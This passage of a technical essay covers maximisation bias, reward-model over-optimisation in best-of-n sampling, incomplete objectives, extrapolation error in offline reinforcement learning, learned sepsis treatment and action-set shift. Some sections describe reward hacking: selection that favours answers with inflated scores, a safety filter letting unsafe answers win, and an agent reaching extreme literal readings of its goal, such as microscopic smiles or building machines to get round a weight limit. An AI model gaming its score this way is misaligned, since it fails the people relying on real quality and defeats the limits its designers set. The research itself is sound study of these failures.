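With a single estimate (N = 1), this is the bias of ordinary Q-learning, which is 0.82γe for ten actions. Two estimates reduce it to 0.46γe, and four bring it almost exactly to zero. With 100 actions, it takes about seven estimates to bring the bias close to zero. Too many estimates make the target too low.

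Removing the bias does not always help learning. In a small test by Lan and colleagues, an agent could take a safe exit worth 0 or enter a room with eight actions whose rewards varied widely around a common average. When that average was 0.1, overestimation drew the agent into the room. Ordinary Q-learning found the right policy fastest, and Double Q-learning settled on a worse one. Double Q-learning was the fastest to find the right policy when the average was −0.1.

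### When more options make the choice worse

Adding options creates more chances for error to inflate the top score, but also more chances for the policy to find a good option. Suppose true values and errors are all independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of a score's distance from the mean is then error. With 10 options, the top score averages 2.2 and the chosen option's true value averages 1.1. With 10,000 options, these averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7. The average overestimate also grows from 1.1 to 2.7, but the policy still chooses better options, so a larger action space is an advantage in this setting.

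The result changes if some options have larger errors than others. Suppose a dispatcher has ten familiar options, each worth 1, and estimates their values with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is 1.15 on average. The dispatcher also has unfamiliar options, each worth 0, whose estimates have a standard error of 0.5.

| Unfamiliar options | Average of their highest estimate | Chance that one of them wins | Average true value of the choice |
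|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | about 10% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.25 | about 65% | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | practically 100% | 0 |

The familiar options are the same in every row, and every estimate is unbiased. The policy fails because taking the maximum favours the group with larger errors, and a large group has more chances to produce an extreme error. Learned policies often have this problem because training data correct the estimates for familiar options but leave extrapolation error in the estimates for unfamiliar ones.

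Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically, combining it with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. For normal distributions, the corrected estimate is

prior average + w × (estimate − prior average), with w = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²),

where σ_v is the spread of true values and σ_e the standard error. If all options have the same prior and the same standard error, the correction removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. In the two-group example it can change the choice. Take a prior average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5 for every option. The top familiar estimate of 1.15 becomes 1.13. With 100 unfamiliar options, their top estimate falls from 1.25 to 0.88, and a familiar option usually wins. With 10,000, it falls only from 1.93 to 1.21, which still beats 1.13. The prior was too generous to the unfamiliar options, which are all worthless.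 Ben-Haim raises this objection to the Bayesian remedy: someone has to supply the prior. The designer also needs to know how large the errors are, and that is hardest to judge for options the training data never covered.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling applies the same selection to language models. The language model generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people would prefer or which are correct. The possible answers form a combinatorial action space far too large to list, and n sets how many of them the reward model compares.

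A simple formula describes how far best-of-n moves the system from the model's ordinary behaviour. Give each answer a rank u, the fraction of the model's ordinary answers that score lower. Ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, with the average taken over the new behaviour. Here it is

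∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula is exact if scores never tie and gives an upper bound otherwise. Its value is 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. This slow growth makes the procedure look less selective than it is. With n = 64, about half of the returned answers come from the top 1 per cent of scores. A reward model may rank answers well overall and still be wrong about that 1 per cent.

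The true value of the highest-scored option depends on how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. The error is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from an enormous error on an ordinary answer. With normal errors, it more likely comes from a moderately large error combined with a moderately high true value.

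Two of their theorems formalize this for a system that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. Both assume that an answer's true value, V, and the error in its score are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of accepted answers back to that of an unselected answer. If the tail of the error is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value of accepted answers grows without limit as the threshold rises.

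Kwa and colleagues prove a related result about KL divergence, which designers often penalise to keep a trained model close to its starting behaviour. For any heavy-tailed score, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. A policy that raises the frequency of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average score, with a divergence of only 0.013. Raising the frequency of scores above a million to one in a million adds the same amount, with a divergence of about 0.00003. If the chance of a score above x were instead e⁻ˣ, a similar gain would require a divergence of about 1, however high the threshold. When the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies score highly, but their average true value stays close to that of the base model.

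Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If a policy gave the best one as its answer 1 per cent of the time, its average score would rise by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13.35, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it does not rule out worse cases.

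Light tails are reassuring only if error is independent of true value. Earlier experiments found that optimising a reward model too hard lowers true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think these results conflict with their theorem because error and true value were dependent. In their example, the true value V is normally distributed and the score has a random error only when V lies between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from answers in that range. They give the limiting true value as 0. With their numbers it is actually 1, but both are well below the value of the excellent answers.

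### What over-optimisation looks like in practice

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the average true quality of the best of n answers as

V(n) = ∫₀¹ q(u) × n·uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where q(u) is the average true quality of answers at score rank u. They prove that V(n) can fall as n grows only if q falls somewhere, so that some higher-scoring answers are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

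Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and the errors in their scores are independent of correctness. If the errors are normal, the proportion of selected answers that are correct approaches 100 per cent as n grows. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, the proportion levels off. When a correct answer adds 1 to the score and the errors have a scale of 1, the ceiling is e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent. With heavy-tailed errors, the proportion may rise at first but eventually returns to 50 per cent. If the errors are normal but larger for wrong answers than for right ones, it falls towards zero. This last case has the same cause as the failure with unfamiliar ambulances, and ordinary accuracy tests can miss it. In one of the simulations where quality declined this way, the score still ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

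Gui and colleagues checked how common such failures are, using public data with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on one Python programming benchmark. With Starling-7B as the scorer, choosing the highest-scored of 32 programs instead of one at random lowered the proportion correct by 16.5 percentage points. With Nemotron-340B, a far larger model, the proportion fell by 7.6 points.

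Kwa and colleagues had also tested a 7-billion-parameter Starling model and found no clear sign of heavy tails, so light tails in one setting do not guarantee light tails in another. The spread of scores alone also predicted failure poorly in the 65 combinations. Labelled answers predicted it much better, because they show whether the highest-scored answers are good. Gui and colleagues used half the data to set a limit on n and the other half to test it. The limit raised the proportion correct by about 9 percentage points in the six bad cases and by less than 1 point over all 65. A standard measure of ranking accuracy predicted the failures almost as well as their own measure of the top scores.

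An unfamiliar input format can also make the top of the ranking less reliable. When Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu-3 reward model answers to mathematics problems without the questions, the proportion of selected answers that were correct peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and by n = 256 it was 6 points below that peak. Accuracy did not clearly decline when they hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, so the missing question alone does not explain the failure.

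Quality that rises with n over the range tested can still fall at larger values. An error confined to the top 0.1 per cent of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000. In simulations with one of the milder heavy-tailed distributions, quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

One response is to select less aggressively. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n, which favours high scores without always taking the highest. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust how aggressively they select for each prompt, based on the distribution of its scores. They recommend selecting almost as aggressively as possible when the tail is light and more cautiously when it is heavy. Their method outperformed fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tasks. They define a heavy tail differently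 from Kwa and colleagues. In *Best-of-Tails*, scores have a maximum, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to it.

A safety filter can add another source of error. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a learned filter that accepts some unsafe answers, an error that selecting for reward can amplify. Suppose 1 per cent of the accepted answers are unsafe and score higher than all the safe ones. The highest-scored of 64 randomly drawn accepted answers is then unsafe 47 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for a single draw.

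### Scores that leave something out

More data can reduce random error in a score, but it can't correct for something important that the score omits. Suppose a city compares thousands of ambulance rosters by response time alone. Rest breaks take vehicles out of service, so the fastest rosters will tend to be those with the fewest breaks. Even if the response times are accurate, the search will find rosters that exhaust the crews, because the score doesn't penalize exhaustion. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares such scores to employment contracts, which routinely fail to cover every circumstance, and advises designers to plan for the gaps.

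Edge instantiation is the hypothesis that, for most goals people might try to specify, the highest-scoring solution is an extreme one that they would not recognise as what they meant. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* (2016) gives the example of an artificial agent told to make people smile. If the score counts smiling faces, the agent scores highest by making an enormous number of microscopic ones, since smaller faces leave room for more. The page credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push its unconstrained features to extreme values.

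Yudkowsky argues that after simple fixes the problem returns in another form. An agent told to fill a cauldron might flood the room if more water scores higher. If it may move no more than 50 kilograms, it can build other machines to move the rest. If any four buckets or more earn full marks, it can still keep adding safeguards to raise the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Quantilizers, which choose at random among good options, are one attempt to avoid always taking the highest-scored option.

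The argument depends on four assumptions: a capable system can pursue almost any goal, human values are too complicated to write down in full, the omitted quantity competes with the scored one (as rest breaks compete with response times), and the search is strong enough to reach extreme scores. Existing systems often do not search that hard. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations, with at most 32 candidate answers to choose from, and in 59 of them the top-scoring answers were no worse than average. This is limited evidence about a system that can search millions of options or invent new ones.

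*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this concern mathematically. In the model, people care about L attributes of the world, and utility rises with each of them, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The system's score covers only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and the system keeps changing the world to raise that score.

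Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The feed starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16, and the system maximizes a score that counts only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first and reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes equal 5. But the score is only 10 at that point and can still go higher, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. The score and utility are then both about 14.1, so utility is lower than at the start.

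Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also give two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a bounded region, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

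The condition excludes some simple cases. If utility is A + B and the budget allows A + B to be at most 10, moving the whole budget to A leaves utility at 10. With diminishing returns, the same move lowers utility, because each further gain in A is worth less than the B it displaces. The size of the loss also depends on how low an attribute can go. Utility in the content feed never falls below 14.1, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the feed as meeting their condition for unlimited loss. Because the constraint uses squares, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

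The assumption of unlimited optimisation matters most for learned policies. A policy that compares ten candidates may stop while higher scores still mean higher utility. With a stronger search or more options, the same scoring function can lead it to the range where higher scores mean lower utility.

Two changes would help in this model. The first is to have the system hold every omitted attribute constant. A suitably chosen score then rises only when utility does, but someone must know which attributes those are and how to control them. The second is to revise the score regularly. Without further assumptions, the only safe policy is still to switch the system off at once, since it might accept a huge loss in an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score. But if the system wastes nothing, and the score covers the attributes that matter most at the time, small improvements in the score are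 certain to raise utility. People must then revise the score before the system's changes to the world alter which attributes matter most.

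## Options the training data never showed

Maximisation bias does most harm when the estimated values of some options have much larger errors than others, as those of unfamiliar options usually do. A system that acts while it learns can reduce those errors by trying the options, but in offline reinforcement learning the system must learn a policy solely from a fixed record of past decisions. Each entry lists a situation, an action, a reward and the situation that followed. The method suits hospitals and emergency services, which hold years of records but can't let an untrained policy experiment on patients. Researchers call the human or machine that made the recorded decisions the behaviour policy. The record's data support is the set of situation-action pairs that occur in it with more than negligible frequency.

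### One value update, step by step

Suppose a city's records contain a situation s′ in which dispatchers always sent ambulance A. The value of sending A is −9, measured in minutes of waiting, and the network has learned this from many examples. The network also estimates values for B and C, which were never sent in s′. Its estimate for B is −12, which happens to be correct. Its estimate for C is −2, but the true value is −13, and the records contain no data that would correct the error.

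The system now updates its estimate for an earlier decision. In situation s, dispatchers often sent ambulance D. The patient waited 5 minutes and the city then reached s′. Without discounting, the target for sending D is

r + the highest Q(s′, a′) = −5 + (−2) = −7.

The correct figure is −5 − 9 = −14. Suppose dispatchers also often sent ambulance E in situation s, and E is worth −10. E is the better choice, but an error about an ambulance that nobody sent makes D score higher, even though dispatchers often sent both D and E.

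Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that unseen actions, not unseen situations, cause the trouble during training, because every update starts from one recorded situation and leads to another. Once in use, the policy can still reach unrecorded situations.

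The error can also feed itself. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, describe the cycle: inflated targets raise the estimates for recorded actions, the network's estimates for unseen actions rise with them, and those become the next targets. Take a single situation in which the recorded action earns 1 and leads back to the same situation, with γ = 0.9. Its true value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the network always rates some unseen action k times as highly as the recorded one, each update sets

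Q = 1 + 0.9 × k × (the previous Q).

With k = 1.05, the estimate settles at 18.2. With k above about 1.11, it grows without limit.

A system learning online would soon correct its mistake about ambulance C. It would send C, the long waits would pull the estimate down towards −13, and the estimate for D would follow. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) note that overestimates can even be useful online, because they lead the system to try new actions. A system learning offline can't try those actions, so the error stays.

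### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup tested how serious this problem is with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. They used DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm. In each of three experiments, one DDPG agent generated the data by controlling the robot, and a second learned from that data without ever controlling the robot.

The first data set contained everything an agent experienced during a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions so that it would try many things. In the second experiment, two agents trained at the same time from the same growing store of data, but only one of them chose the actions. The third data set contained a million steps of skilled hopping by a fully trained expert.

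The second agent did much worse than the agent that had produced its data in all three cases. When the two trained side by side, the gap appeared in every trial, although they used the same algorithm and data. The acting agent's only advantage was that its own mistakes entered the data and corrected its estimates. An agent trained on expert data failed to learn the task. It soon began to choose actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. A record of skilled hopping contains few bad actions, so the critic has few examples from which to learn that they are bad.

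Broad enough data can greatly reduce the problem. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) discuss an earlier Atari study in which standard algorithms nearly matched online learning when trained on an agent's whole history of 50 million steps, including its early mistakes. Their own experiments used 10 million steps from a single partly trained agent that sometimes acted at random. Many of the algorithms they tested, including some designed for offline use, did worse than that agent.

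### Remedies and what they give up

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the remedy that came with the Hopper experiments, restricts the maximum to actions like those in the data. A second network, G, learns to imitate the behaviour policy. For a continuous action, BCQ draws several candidates from G, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest value estimate. The version for discrete actions is simpler:

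π(s) = the a with the highest Q(s, a), among actions where G(a | s) / (highest G in s) > τ.

Suppose dispatchers sent A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent, C 9 per cent and D 1 per cent. With τ = 0.3, the policy may choose A or B, because B is half as common as A, but C and D fall below the threshold. Setting τ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning, and raising it towards 1 gives plain imitation. In the earlier example, only A passes the test in s′, so the target for sending D is the correct −14.

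BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in every Hopper experiment, although direct imitation did better on the expert data. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that a simple table-based version does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded situation, if actions have deterministic effects and the record consists of complete sequences. The drawback is that BCQ only considers actions that appear often enough in the record, so it will never send ambulance C, even if C is the best choice.

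Conservative Q-learning leaves every action available but lowers the estimates of those the data do not support. For each recorded decision, Kumar and colleagues minimise

α × [log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + ½ × (Q(s, a_rec) − target)²,

where a_rec is the recorded action and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is the usual error in the value estimate. The logarithm in the first term is close to the highest estimate in the situation, so the bracket is large when some other action outscores the recorded one. With estimates of −9, −12 and −2 for A, B and C, it is about 7.0, and almost all the downward pressure falls on C. If C's estimate falls to −12, the bracket shrinks to 0.09 and the pressure nearly disappears.

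With a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This guarantee applies only to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimates for common actions may still be too high. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action appears in the record for every situation, which fails when the action space is large. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless report final returns two to five times those of earlier methods on many tasks.

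The penalty can make the estimates too pessimistic, because it also lowers them for good actions that are missing from the data. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) addresses this by building targets from several consecutive recorded steps instead of one. The estimates are then closer to the behaviour policy's actual returns and need a smaller penalty. The method consistently beat single-step methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline tasks.

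Implicit Q-learning never asks for the value of an unseen action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train a separate network V to estimate how good a situation is if the policy picks one of the better recorded actions. V minimises

τ × u² if u is positive, and (1 − τ) × u² if u is negative, where u = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here τ is a different constant from the one in BCQ. With τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions. A larger τ penalises V more for being too low than for being too high, which moves V towards the value of the best recorded action. If two equally common actions are worth 0 and 10, V is 5 at τ = 0.5, 9 at τ = 0.9 and 9.9 at τ = 0.99. Q then learns from the target r + γV(s′), which contains no maximum over actions. The policy learns by imitating the recorded actions, each weighted by exp(β(Q(s,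 a) − V(s))), so it copies the better ones more.

This rule gives little weight to rare successes. If the action worth 10 makes up 1 per cent of the record and the other actions are worth 0, V is 0.83 at τ = 0.9 and 5 at τ = 0.99. Raising τ further helps in theory, but V then depends on a few examples whose estimated values may be wrong.

All three methods can improve on the people or programs that produced the data, because they can join a good opening from one recorded sequence to a good ending from another. Implicit Q-learning did especially well on maze tasks that require this. But none of them can be relied on to find an improvement that nobody tried. If dispatchers always sent the closest free ambulance, the record contains no case of sending a slightly more distant one to keep the east of the city covered. BCQ excludes that choice, conservative Q-learning lowers its estimated value,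 and implicit Q-learning never estimates its value. A designer who loosens the restriction to allow it also allows bad actions that the record omits.

### When nearly every combination is missing

The dilemma is worse when each action combines several parts. A million records of six-call emergencies, all from comparable situations and each with a different assignment of ambulances to calls, would cover 0.8 per cent of the 127 million possible joint assignments. Yet each of the 150 pairings of one ambulance with one call would appear about 40,000 times on average. A rule that permits only recorded assignments would therefore reject more than 99 per cent of the options, even those made up of familiar pairings.

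Checking only whether each part of an option is familiar is too permissive. Doctors may often prescribe each of two drugs but never both together, because the combination is dangerous. The check would accept the pair because each drug is familiar. It is impossible to tell from the record alone whether a missing combination is harmful or just uncommon.

*BraVE* (Branch Value Estimation; Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2024) takes the strict approach and makes it fast enough for large action spaces. It arranges the joint actions in a tree, where each node is a complete action with some parts chosen and the rest left at a default value. At each node, a network estimates the value of that action and the best value available down each branch. The search follows the branch with the highest estimate and stops when the current action scores at least as well as anything below it. In the paper's three-part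 example, the starting action [0, 0, 0] scores 8 and the best branch is estimated at 11, so the search continues. It stops at [1, 1, 0], which scores 16, because the remaining branch is estimated at only 1. The number of evaluations grows in proportion to the number of parts, not the number of combinations.

BraVE removes branches that contain no recorded action. It also lowers the target when the chosen action differs from the recorded one. The pruning depends on whether an action occurs anywhere in the data set, so an action recorded in one situation can remain available in another where its effects are unknown. In those cases, BraVE relies on the lowered target to discourage the choice.

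The tests used an artificial grid with up to 11 dimensions. At each step the agent could combine any of the available moves, two for each dimension, which gives 2²² or about 4.2 million actions with 11 dimensions. Some squares were pits that ended the attempt with a heavy penalty, and two moves that were safe alone could lead into a pit when combined. The data came from a planner that took the best action 10 per cent of the time and a random valid one otherwise. Landers and colleagues compared BraVE with implicit Q-learning and with a version of BCQ that adds up a separate value for each part of the action.

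| Grid | Joint actions | BraVE | BCQ with separate parts | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dimensions, no pits | 65,536 | −8.2 | −24.4 | −27.0 |
| 8 dimensions, pits in half the interior | 65,536 | −54.8 | −902.6 | −106.4 |
| 8 dimensions, pits throughout the interior | 65,536 | −41.6 | −1,131.4 | −112.4 |
| 2 dimensions, five pits | 16 | −7.5 | −531.5 | −12.1 |
| 6 dimensions, five pits | 4,096 | −12.4 | −18.9 | −37.8 |

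Higher scores are better. In the row with 16 actions, adding up separate values failed badly while implicit Q-learning came close to BraVE, so the failure came from the interaction between moves, not the number of options. The number of options also mattered. In the largest grid without pits, which had 4.2 million actions, BraVE scored −18.6 and implicit Q-learning scored −66.9. BraVE's results varied widely when pits were common, and Landers and colleagues acknowledge that it performs poorly when good combinations are missing from its tree. A data set made mostly of random actions also omits fewer such combinations than one recording the habits of a human workforce would.

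Structured Policy Initialization (SPIN) instead tries to learn which parts of an action belong together, so that the policy can use combinations that the recorded data lacks. In *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, Landers, Killian and colleagues (2026) first train a network, without using rewards, to fill in hidden parts of recorded actions from the situation and the remaining parts. They then freeze the network and train only small additional components to choose good actions, in most tests with the objective of implicit Q-learning.

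SPIN was tested on simulated robots with 6 to 38 action dimensions, each divided into 3 to 30 settings. Averaged over four robots and four kinds of data, it scored 594, compared with 572 for SAINT, 558 for a policy that chooses each part of an action separately and 555 for one that chooses the parts in sequence. SPIN took 223 minutes to reach a common target, compared with 558 for the separate policy and 845 for SAINT. Its advantage depended heavily on the data. With a mixture of random, mediocre and expert behaviour, SPIN averaged 499 and SAINT 439. With expert data alone, SPIN averaged 779 and the separate policy 778. The headline improvement of 39 per cent comes from a single robot trained on the mixed data.

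The largest test used a robot dog with 38 action dimensions and 30 settings for each, or about 1.35 × 10⁵⁶ joint actions. No data set had more than 2 million steps, so almost every joint action was unseen. But neighbouring settings of a joint have similar effects, which makes the task easier. SPIN scored 704, SAINT 563 and the separate policy 485.

A further test on the same robot measured how well the frozen network had learned the structure of actions. A simple classifier using the network's output predicted 90.0 per cent of the individual parts correctly but only 4.5 per cent of whole actions. If errors in the 38 parts were independent, it would have got 0.90³⁸, or 1.8 per cent, of whole actions right, and Landers and colleagues take the excess as evidence that training taught the network how joints work together. The excess is weaker evidence than it looks, because an untrained network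 also showed one. It got 76.6 per cent of parts and 0.10 per cent of whole actions right, while independence would predict only 0.004 per cent of whole actions. Errors can cluster because some situations are easier than others. SPIN's score on the tasks is better evidence for it.

### Learned treatment for sepsis

Missing data can be a serious problem even with only 25 options, as in the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The right balance is uncertain, and hospitals have large records of past treatment. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described a learned policy in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The policy sorted patients into 750 states and every four hours chose one of five levels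 of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible combinations. Its reward was based on survival.

On average, the policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given. A later model, described in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), would also have given vasopressors more often, to 14.1 per cent of patients in the first two hours rather than the 10.7 per cent who received them.

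Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected to the evaluation that gave the policy its high estimated value. It gave most weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would have, and almost none to the others. Hard cases therefore did little to lower a policy's score if the policy chose different treatments from the doctors. They pointed out that under the same evaluation, a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored better than the doctors. They also built their own version of the policy, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

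Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the reconstruction used a different model and a small, different group of patients, so one odd case proved little about the original. They argued that the no-drug policy scored well because the method could judge it only on patients healthy enough to have received no drugs. This bias, they said, could hardly explain a policy that gave more vasopressor than doctors did. They also stressed that the system was a research demonstration that needed prospective testing before clinical use.

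They guarded against extrapolation error in a similar way to BCQ, by limiting the policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time, slightly above the 4 per cent that an equal split among the 25 options would give. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less.

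Komorowski and colleagues conceded that where the policy and the doctors differ, the record supports few conclusions about which was right. Agreement over a whole course of treatment is also rarer than agreement on one decision. The average course in their data lasted about 14 steps. If a policy matched the doctors half the time at each step, independently, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received the policy's treatment throughout. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* reports that, with a different sepsis algorithm, changing the input features, the time step, the reward or even the random seed could change the learned policy significantly.

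Recent research has shifted towards how such advice affects doctors' decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that compares each patient with similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest predicted mortality. The system learns from the same kind of record, but without reinforcement learning. Among 6,928 patients outside its training data, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions overall. The advantage disappeared, and may have reversed, among patients with a wide range of viable treatments. These estimates come from the same family of methods that Jeter and colleagues criticised.

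The team then gave six difficult written cases to 228 critical care physicians and had a panel of five experts rate the possible treatments. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1 per cent of the time. Those who saw the system's single recommendation did so 56.3 per cent of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time, but many physicians chose a neighbouring treatment when the advice was poor. The study involved no patients. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* recommends careful validation, attention to causes and prospective evaluation before hospitals deploy policies learned by reinforcement.

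## Options that are new, renamed or rearranged

An action-set shift is a change in the available options between training and use. For example, a city may buy a paramedic motorcycle, a hospital may start stocking a new drug, or a software company may rename a function that an agent calls every day. Even a complete record of past decisions contains no data on an option added later. A policy can cope with one kind of shift and fail at another.

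### Five kinds of change

| Change | Ambulance dispatch | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| An option appears | The city buys a paramedic motorcycle | A server offers a new tool |
| An option disappears | The helicopter leaves service | A tool stops working |
| An option gets a new name | Ambulance 7 becomes ambulance 12 | `search_map_coordinates` becomes `lookup_location_latlong` |
| An option keeps its name but has a new effect | Ambulance 7 no longer carries a stretcher | A ticket-price tool applies a different discount |
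| The required order changes | Crews must collect a doctor before reaching the patient instead of afterwards | A tool that needed a phone number now returns one |

When an option is removed, the policy can skip it and take the next best, but its value estimates for other options may depend on the missing one. Suppose sending ambulance B takes 5 minutes and leads to a state where the best next choice is the helicopter, worth −4. B's learned value is −5 − 4 = −9, which beats ambulance C at −11. If the helicopter leaves service and the next-best choice in that state is worth −10, B is worth −15, but the policy will still send B until someone retrains it.

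The effect of a new name depends on how the policy identifies its options. A policy that picks ambulances by their position in a list ignores the numbers painted on them but fails if the list changes order. A language-model agent reads tool names as text, so a new name changes its input even when the tool works as before.

### Why a fixed output layer cannot use a new action

Many policies end in a layer with one output per action. The network turns the state into a list of features, h, and gives action i the score

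score(i) = wᵢ · h + bᵢ,

where training sets the weights wᵢ and bᵢ separately for each action. A dispatcher trained with 25 ambulances has 25 sets of weights and none for a 26th. An engineer can add a 26th output, but until further training its score will be arbitrary. The weights also belong to positions. If two ambulances swap places in the list, the policy continues to score each position as if the old vehicle were there.

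Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, showed both problems in Algorithm Distillation. This method trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the full learning histories of other reinforcement-learning agents. The transformer can then improve at a new task by using the history of its own attempts, without changing its weights. The transformer's output layer could not accept a larger set of actions, and its success rate fell when the researchers shuffled the actions or replaced them with others. Adding shuffled action sets to the training data did not help.

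### Scoring an action by what it does

A policy can avoid the fixed layer by taking information about each action as an input. Jain, Szot and Lim (2020), in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, first collect observations of every action outside the task, such as videos of a tool striking various objects. An encoder network compresses all the observations of one action into a single vector, c. It learns to do so without rewards, by reconstructing the observations from c. The policy then applies the same scoring function f to every available action:

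π(aᵢ | s) = exp f(cᵢ, s) / Σⱼ exp f(cⱼ, s).

The function has the same number of weights whether there are three actions or three thousand, and the order of the actions makes no difference. To add the motorcycle, the city would record some motorcycle journeys, encode them and add one more vector to the list.

A policy trained this way can still overfit to its training actions. It collects its own data, so if it settles early on a few actions, it learns little about how to score the rest. Jain and colleagues therefore offer a different random subset of actions in each episode and reward the policy for varying its choices. They also select the final version by its performance on a separate set of validation actions. In one of their four test environments, an agent crosses a maze using skills. Each skill is a sequence of five moves, each in one of four directions, giving 4⁵ = 1,024 skills. About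 half are used for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. They report that their policies could solve tasks with actions that were not used in training, including physics puzzles with unseen tools.

The approach assumes that someone has already observed each new action, and that the observations cover whatever matters for the task. Recordings of the motorcycle on dry roads would not show how it handles in rain.

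### Learning new actions during use

Headless-AD, the method that Sinii and colleagues propose, needs no prior observations. It gives every action a random vector and draws new vectors at each training step, so the network cannot attach a lasting meaning to any of them. The input starts with the vectors of all available actions, followed by the history of actions, observations and rewards. The network outputs a vector of its own, â, and the policy either takes the action whose vector has the highest dot product with â or samples with probabilities

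P(aᵢ) = exp(â · eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(â · eⱼ),

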